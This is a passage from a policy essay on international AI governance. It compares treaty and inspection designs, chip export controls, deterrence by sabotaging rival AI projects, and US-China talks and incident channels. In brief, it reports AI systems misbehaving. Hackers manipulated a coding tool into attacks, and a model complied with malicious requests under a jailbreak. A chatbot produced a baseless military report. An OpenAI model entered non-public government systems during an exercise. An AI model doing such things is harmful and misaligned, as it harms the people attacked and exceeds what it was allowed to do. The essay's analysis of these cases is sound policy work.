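|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, with room for others later | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Voting | Consensus, so each member has a veto | A majority for most decisions |
| Permission for a medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as consent, though it can ask for more time |
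| Ordering a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | A majority of the council |
| What the agency tells governments about declared runs | Everything, to the United States and China | Nothing, unless it finds a violation |
| Who pays | Council members | All members, on a scale based on the UN's |

The first version is realistic, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign a treaty that lets a majority of other countries search its data centres. But the veto would let China and the United States block inspections on their own territory, so challenge inspections would work mainly against other countries. Each would still have its own intelligence, the routine inspectors at declared sites and the right to act alone on credible evidence. A veto might itself look like evidence of a violation, but that inference can be badly wrong, as it was when Iraq restricted inspectors'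 access to Saddam Hussein's palaces.

In the second version, no single country could stop a search. Once the council called one, the great powers would have to admit inspectors or openly break the treaty. Countries that control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, would also have a better chance of a vote than in the first version, where they have none until the United States and China agree to let them in.

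The two versions also differ in how they protect secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that arms control fails when inspection reveals too much, and Scher and colleagues would share everything inspectors learned with both rivals. Their list of approved methods reduces the danger, because code should contain few tricks worth stealing if everyone has to train models in the same permitted ways. The treaty also allows more limited physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, which are among the places where a government would be most likely to hide a banned project. The agency on the book's website would keep lawful training confidential, which protects secrets better but requires each side to believe an agency it does not control.

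### Designs that leave inspection to governments

Other proposals keep foreign inspectors further from the companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms. A state would qualify if its regulation met agreed minimum standards. The organisation would check the state's regulators, who would check the companies. Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states AI chips. The international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules work in a broadly similar way.

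Under this scheme, no company would have to show its code to a rival's inspector, and a small country would have a strong commercial reason to join. The scheme seems well suited to careless companies whose governments want them to behave. It is much weaker when the government itself is racing, because good regulation of private firms reveals little about a secret state project. The trade penalty is also harder to use against a large economy. Members could shut out a small one fairly cheaply, but refusing Chinese or American goods would hurt nearly everyone.

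*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a combination of national and international controls. Countries would regulate their own developers, for example by requiring reports on data centre use and approval before training. An International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise those national systems. A separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons.

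*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that would oversee audits of AI companies' models, information security and governance, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Lehane suggested something similar in May, but his proposal as reported did not include the power to pause development. A network could start sooner than a new agency because some of the institutes already exist. But its members would be national bodies, and an American institute that ordered a Chinese company to stop would face the same distrust as the American government.

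### Chips and uranium

Chips are in some respects easier to control than uranium, though critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that the two are nothing alike. Uranium lies in the ground in many countries, while Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market in the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for millennia. If inspectors missed some old chips but controlled the new ones, the hidden stock would gradually matter less, unless algorithms improved fast enough to make up for its age.

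In other respects, AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards (its accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material) depend partly on comparing what enters a plant with what leaves, so that missing material serves as a warning. A banned training run doesn't use up any chips, so every chip could still be in its rack after the model had been trained. Inspectors therefore have to check what the chips are doing as well as where they are, and the methods for checking what they are doing are newer and less certain.

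AI models also differ from nuclear bombs in how easily they can be copied. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but a thief who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

Defenders of the comparison can still argue that a very large AI project, like a bomb project, needs a scarce physical input that few suppliers can make. That is a good reason to give inspectors access to chip factories and data centres, but it doesn't show that they would do as well there as in a nuclear plant. The comparison will also weaken if developers learn to get the same results from fewer or more ordinary chips, which is why Scher and colleagues thought it necessary to restrict research as well.

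### Whether an agency would come too late

Nuclear diplomacy was slow. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 and founded the agency in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it much of its present work, took effect only in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years, longer than ChatGPT has existed, before they signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

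The MIRI plan is meant to save time by starting with two governments and letting others join later. Scher and colleagues think that states could locate the large data centres within days or weeks of an agreement, and intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are. Human inspectors would do the early checking, so nobody would have to wait for better monitoring technology. If a discovery made the limits unsafe, the agency's head could change them immediately for 30 days. After that, the council would have to approve the change, and either the United States or China could block it.

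Stopping the biggest training runs on the day of signature would also give the inspectors time, because the new agency would be catching up with a field that was moving slowly. During the first months, each side would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which can find very large sites but can't see what goes on inside them. A halt is a reasonable answer to the worry about how long it takes to build an agency, but it would not shorten the years that governments may spend arguing before they sign.

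Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and want a text ready for when it does. That is sensible, but the treaty's limits can become outdated. They were set for the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieves what would have taken between four and five times as many in mid-2025. Keeping the same margin of safety would mean lowering the ceiling to about 2 × 10²³.

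In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this assumption no longer holds. A treaty signed now would probably have to cover what companies do with the models they already have, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

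Some of the slow work could start without a treaty. The first stages of their plan involve only modest steps, such as a joint declaration, a secure line between American and Chinese AI officials, and advance notice of very large training runs. Governments could also start tracking chips and fund the development of chips that reliably report their own use. Scher and colleagues expect the most secure designs to take two to five years.

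## The case for keeping a lead and deterring rivals

Some officials and AI executives would rather not depend on a treaty, or would sign one only if they could manage without it. They expect rivals to cheat when they can and think a secret lead in AI could decide a conflict, so they consider it safest to stay ahead. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A few days later, President Donald Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

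### What a rival might do

Anthropic wants a slowdown, but it has also made one of the most detailed cases for staying ahead. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party wants to control the most important technologies and has no interest in sharing them. His evidence included a spying campaign that Anthropic detected that September. Hackers manipulated the company's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

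Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds examples of Chinese laboratories evading export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100 chips, that sum would buy about 80,000, enough for 5,000 clusters of the minimum size their treaty would require to be declared.

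None of this proves that China would break a treaty. It never agreed to the American export ban, and its commerce ministry rejects the related charge that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. But if the prosecutors are right, a very large number of chips can go missing, which is a concern for any treaty that relies on counting them.

Much of Anthropic's argument concerns repression inside China. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. That is true, so the hacking campaign is better evidence of a threat to foreigners than the surveillance in Xinjiang.

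The most concrete example of the benefits of a lead also involves hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure. An attacker can exploit a secret flaw at once, without building any factories, and the victim may not know that it has fallen behind.

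The case is weaker for conventional war. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives AI-driven drones as his example of Chinese military dominance, but drones have to be manufactured. By Chhabra's own figures, China already has more than twice America's manufacturing and defence industrial base, and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity. Bauschard points out that a country can lead on a benchmark without being able to defeat the other side's defences.

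### Chips as the way to stay ahead

The United States introduced sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about misuse by anyone became a policy of slowing China. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The best American-designed chips were then about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many.

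Chhabra asked for stricter controls on chips, and for allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines. The machines matter more in the long run than smuggled chips, because a factory can use them to keep producing chips. Chhabra also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad or using the best American models. He warned against selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, but Xiong (2026), in the Chinese report *AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* ("AI's biggest risk is China overtaking America"), notes that the Trump administration has made an exception for it.

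Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader cuts back on safety when it sees a rival close behind.

The length of the lead also limits how much a country can slow down alone. If the leader halves its speed while its rival continues at full speed, a 12-month lead lasts two years. The leader makes one year's progress in that time, so it gains 12 months for safety work. If export controls cut the rival's speed to three-quarters, the same lead lasts four years and the leader gains two years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The lead that Anthropic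 wants would be about enough to gain that time, but the lead of roughly three months that Raschka found between public models would be too short, even with the rival slowed.

American companies have acquired about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones since 2022 but lead by only three months, which raises doubts about the strategy. Anthropic says the gap is small because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them in South-East Asia and copy American models. If so, tighter enforcement should widen it. If the gap stays small after the loopholes close, compute probably matters less than Anthropic thinks. Chhabra answered doubters by asking where China would be without the controls, a reasonable question that nobody can answer directly.

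Others want to keep the lead but don't intend to use it for safety. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win, either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model don't suit open-weight models, and China already leads there, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. The second route is harder to defend, because reaching superintelligence first is a victory only if the winner can control it. Amodei wants to slow down because that control is in doubt.

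### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that loses its lead could still threaten to wreck the leader's AI project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

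A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and cause a disaster. Either fear is a reason to stop the project. The government could start with spying and covert interference in the training, go on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort. Since every government can foresee this, none should think a bid for dominance worth trying, even without trust or a signed agreement between them.

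For this to work, governments must be able to see each other's projects, know which step would provoke an attack, and be able to reach the sites. They must also succeed very often. Suppose that a successful bid is worth *G*, that a wrecked one costs *C*, and that rivals stop a bid in time with probability *q*. The threat deters only if

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

In the Cold War, a country that attacked its rival risked its own destruction, so even a modest chance of retaliation was frightening. A country racing to build advanced AI risks losing its data centres. If the prize is worth ten times as much as the data centres, the chance of losing them has to be above about 91% to deter the country from racing.

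Detecting a rival's project is probably the hardest part of deterrence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that states could miss real breakthroughs and also raise false alarms. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only give a wide range for how much progress there had sped up, and a foreign spy would be unlikely to do as well. Recursive self-improvement also comes gradually, so it is hard to tell when a project has crossed the red line. Any attack has to come before training ends, because the winner can then copy the finished weights to other sites.

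A mistaken attack could start a war. When the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities. This would reduce the danger, though each country would have to leave its most valuable computers within reach of its enemies.

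The threat of sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the pursuit of a lead. A two-year lead, with AI helping to build its successors, looks a lot like the bid for dominance that is supposed to provoke an attack.

### The same reasoning in China

Chinese readers have already seen a version of this threat. In *美方是真急了* ("The Americans are really rattled"), Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, describes a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He says it urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach human-level general AI first. Hu accepts that this is not US policy but thinks it shows what the American strategic elite would like to do. He also reports that the CIA's deputy director said in a speech that private Chinese AI and chip companies could be legitimate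 targets for espionage.

Hu concludes that China should not expect the United States to keep to the rules, and that China withstood American pressure in 2025 through its own strength. The same reasoning would also fit Chhabra's Senate testimony if the two countries were swapped.

Chinese commentators object to American talk of restraint partly because it comes from the country in the lead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who thinks that a leader wants all its competitors to slow down once its lead becomes hard to hold. An equal speed limit for everyone would keep the United States in first place. Ma also predicts that no company will really slow down, and thinks each only wants the others to.

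Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published its call for a coordinated pause in June, three days after filing confidentially to go public, and released a new leading model five days after the call. The researchers at Fudan, in Shanghai, think that a pause led by companies could become a tool of competition between states. Like American experts, they also doubt that anyone could verify such a pause.

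Safety rules can look like containment. In *谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？* ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (2026) points out that in June the US Commerce Department temporarily barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Hu considers this an artificial technology gap and contrasts it with Chinese models that anyone can download. But free release carries risks. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

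These are mostly state newspapers and the experts they choose to quote, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private. Anthropic's interest in selling shares doesn't show that its warnings are false. But Ma's point about the ranking would hold even if every American who favoured a slowdown were sincere.

### Talks and export controls together

Amodei wants both an American lead and an international agreement. His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. He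 expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again argues that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang calls this contradictory because it asks China for help while trying to slow it down.

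In June, according to Xiong, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but this does not slow AI development in either country. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The lead may therefore have made China more willing to talk while giving the United States less reason to accept limits.

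The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to each side. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control, but the Soviet Union refused a plan that let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after NATO had begun deploying its own in Europe.

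China's gain from signing would depend on the kind of limit. An equal speed limit would preserve the American lead, so China has little reason to want one unless it is very worried about accidents. A fixed ceiling on training would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited, which should appeal more to Beijing and less to anyone who shares Bessent's fears. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance can't be limited to members of an alliance. Some kind of offer to China is therefore hard to avoid.

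Chips are the obvious thing to offer, and access to hardware is the main reward for joining Scher and colleagues' treaty. If the United States keeps its export controls whatever China does, China loses nothing by refusing a deal. The best reason not to trade chips for promises is that chips are hard to recover once sold, even if the other government breaks its promise the next day. Renting out computing time in monitored data centres outside China would be easier to reverse, but Amodei wants to cut off that kind of access.

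## The case for building trust in small steps

Rival governments that won't agree to chip sales or inspectors can still make a first agreement to talk, warn each other about accidents, run the same tests on their models and pay for joint research. People who favour this approach expect each step to make the next one easier, though they don't expect any single step to slow AI down. Talks can settle what counts as an "incident", a definition that an alert system needs. An alert system also needs staff on both sides who know each other, and those people could later compare test results. Engineers who have tested models together would find it easier to design monitoring equipment that both governments accept.

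The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how much these steps could help. When monitors caught half of all lone racers, the risk of a false alarm raised the trust needed from 67% to 77%. A good alert channel would reduce false alarms, and joint research could help monitors catch more lone racers.

Rivals also learn about each other from kept promises. A government might start out 50% sure that its rival is sincere. A sincere rival would keep a small promise 95% of the time, and an insincere one would keep it 60% of the time because doing so requires some sacrifice. After two kept promises, the government should be about 71% sure of its rival, which is enough for the agreement without false alarms. But if the promise is so easy that an insincere rival would keep it 90% of the time, four kept promises raise the figure to only 55%, and it takes 13 to reach about 67%. Small steps therefore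 have to require some sacrifice, as Kydd's theory of signals also implies.

### A hotline, rules for warships and a shared experiment

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. It carried text by teleprinter, and operators at both ends tested it around the clock. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, and were not joining the war. The hotline limited no weapons, but it was permanently staffed, so nobody had to negotiate over how to send a message.

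The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the American and Soviet navies behaved, without making either country give up any ships. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and use standard signals, and it banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became rarer, though in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

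The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested ways to monitor a nuclear treaty. The treaty, signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the tests. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which record the tremor from far away. American officials wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which indicates the size of the explosion. In August, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American test, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The governments signed new monitoring rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

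In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The experiment cost little by the standards of arms control, and it showed that Soviet officials could tolerate American instruments in a very sensitive place.

These examples are encouraging, but it took 25 years to get from the hotline to the joint experiment. The scientists also had an agreed limit to check and a physical quantity to measure, while AI has neither. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study of what nuclear treaties can teach AI negotiators, suggests that governments could save time by setting up an incomplete system early, with enough authority and precedent behind it to close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. Harack and colleagues similarly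 expect early research and policy changes to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. On this view, a weak arrangement is worth having if it is designed to be extended.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The results of the September meeting were the first to include an AI dialogue and an incident channel, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?").

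Wang connects the first discussion of AI within the regular trade talks between China and the United States with a near miss that CNN had reported two days earlier, on September 18. That spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Neither government has linked the near miss to the talks, and the connection rests only on the dates. The case also shows a limit of hotlines, since American officers believed the report and couldn't have warned China about the AI's mistake until someone found it.

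In the September agreement, both governments promised to open a channel for incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. China's own announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both promises, which matters because the United States had pushed hardest for the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry treats the September trade talks as the first session of the dialogue.

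The White House had already set a limit on where dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In prepared remarks in New York on November 10, Bessent said the two countries expected to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Comparing tests would be a larger step than sending alerts, because each side would have to explain what it considers dangerous. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

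Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major operations, which would leave out many smaller attacks. The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention a military pledge.

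So the leaders did discuss AI in November. It is less clear whether their officials held the promised session of the dialogue, since neither account describes one or reports that the incident channel is open. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. The pledge also covers a part of AI that is particularly hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just pressed a button. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

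### What the incident channel still lacks

A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

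A recent accident shows why these details matter. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been exposed. Australia is an American ally, but if a Chinese company's model had done the same to an American agency, officials in Washington might well have assumed it was espionage.

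The Chinese government would use a threshold to decide whether to report such an accident. The threshold could, for example, cover any AI system that enters another country's computers without permission, even if it does no damage. A stricter threshold would produce fewer alerts but leave more room for suspicion. Stan reports that the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Wang thinks the two countries might disagree over who decides which incidents qualify, since China insists on equal treatment and won't want Washington to write the definition.

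The staff would need information to pass on as well as a telephone. In the days before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own test, the US government couldn't have warned anyone. An international channel therefore depends on national rules that make companies report accidents quickly.

Agreed responses are probably the most difficult part. A government caught hacking could use the channel to say that its AI had acted by accident. The other side would have no reason to believe this without evidence, such as records of the test, which could reveal how good the model is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive. The two sides could also practise with invented incidents, which would reveal gaps in the procedure without exposing a real model.

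### A joint paper on verification

On November 24, a few days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper by twelve researchers, including Chinese and Western scholars. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check together. It starts from the premise that broad aims have to become concrete claims that someone can test. "AI should remain under human control" is too vague to test, but if a company claims it tested a particular model before using it, a checker can look for evidence of that test.

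They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. A checker can question people and read records, ask for technical proof that a computer did what its owner says, or monitor the chips and buildings where the work happens. Each source of evidence has different weak points. Employees can lie, for instance, and a proof about one computer doesn't cover another that its owner has hidden. The researchers acknowledge that some methods are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more testing with governments and companies.

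The paper also considers how to develop verification tools that both sides trust. A government will suspect a back door in a monitoring device supplied by its rival, and the rival will distrust any device the government built for itself. Britain and Norway faced a similar problem when they began studying how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads in 2007. Together they designed a detector that would confirm the presence of weapons material without displaying secret details. American and Chinese engineers could also design their equipment together, test it on a computer that held no valuable models, and let each side try to cheat it. Neither government would have to open a working data centre until the equipment had survived those attempts.

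Shih and colleagues can't commit either government to anything. But researchers from both countries managed to agree on a text about verification, the issue that American and Chinese experts most often say would make a pause fail.

### What the wider forums can do

Several larger forums could spread an agreement beyond the United States and China. Britain proposed the newest on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). None of these forums could make a country or company stop a training run.

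| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Publish yearly assessments of the evidence, without telling governments what to do |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Let governments compare policies, without binding them |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join a body China proposed in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home | Coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI; China's proposal did not provide for inspectors |
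| Network of national AI institutes | Testing bodies from ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China | Run joint tests and agree on methods |
| Manchester Compact | G20 countries, if Britain wins their support during its presidency in 2027 | Set principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |

The network of institutes is closest to the technical work that small steps require, because its members have already tested models together. American officials would find it hard to accept China as a member, but the institutes could share a few harmless test questions with Chinese researchers without admitting China. The UN forums include China and nearly every other country, but they deal only with non-military AI.

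The two main powers also disagree about where this work should be done. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel and has asked the G20 not to govern AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in front of the other leaders in Shenzhen. The Manchester Compact would need approval from the G20, which includes both countries. Its section on disclosing incidents looks the most promising, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted that idea between themselves.

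### Talks as a substitute for action

Critics of small steps worry that a government can use talks to avoid doing anything else. In the early 1970s, for example, the US Senate was considering proposals to bring many American troops home from Europe. President Richard Nixon's administration argued that the US shouldn't withdraw them when it was about to negotiate cuts on both sides. The negotiations opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement.

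Agreements and talks between China and the United States have a poor record. In 1998 the two countries signed an agreement on military safety at sea, partly modelled on the American-Soviet one. It didn't prevent a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and China cancelled meetings under it in 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement and held no second round that year. Beijing tends to treat contact as a reward for good relations, so a channel may fail when relations are bad and it is most needed.

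Other talks did lead to binding rules. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later they agreed to mandatory cuts in the chemicals destroying it. In Europe, the Helsinki accords of 1975 asked countries on both sides of the Cold War to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the figure to 13,000 and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. A treaty limiting tanks and other heavy weapons followed in 1990.

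These successes had other causes besides talks. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for the ozone-destroying products, and Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow the year before the 1986 agreement. But when conditions improved, negotiators had a forum, some data and a draft to work from. In both cases, the participants had also planned further meetings to tighten the rules. Kratsios has ruled out a similar process for AI, at least if it leads to global governance. His statement still leaves room for a treaty between America and China, because that wouldn't have to involve a world body.

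The AI talks haven't slowed the competition so far. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition. The talks may be robust enough to survive a dispute over chips, or they may matter too little for either side to cancel them.

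The objection that talks replace action is strongest when a government is putting off a serious alternative. Neither Washington nor Beijing was about to accept inspectors in 2026, so their dialogue probably hasn't taken the place of a treaty. It could still take the place of national rules if officials tell their legislators to wait for the other side.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a definition of an AI incident and name the offices that will answer calls about one. Either leader could agree to this while still planning to race the other on AI, so agreeing would be weak evidence of their intentions. A refusal would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to see what either side would lose by agreeing.

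## The case for national regulators and police instead of a world agency

A government doesn't need its rivals' agreement to arrest a hacker or regulate a company on its own soil. Supporters of national control think these powers cover most of what people want an AI police force to do. Fraud and breaking into a hospital's network are crimes in nearly every country, whether or not the criminal used a chatbot. Police, courts and regulators already exist, while a world agency would need a treaty, a budget and staff before it could open its first case. Many supporters also think a body able to watch the world's computers would be dangerous in itself.

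### How companies and police deal with misuse today

The company that runs a model is often the first to see someone misuse it. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic's investigators look for suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and identify the user where they can. They then ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards, and share their findings with governments and other companies when they think it relevant.

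One case from 2026 went through most of these steps and then reached the police. ShinyHunters is a loose group of hackers who steal companies' data and threaten to publish it unless the companies pay. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI connects the group with more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in payments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected members used Claude. They broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, took steps to catch the same people if they returned, and contacted the authorities, other companies and the victims.

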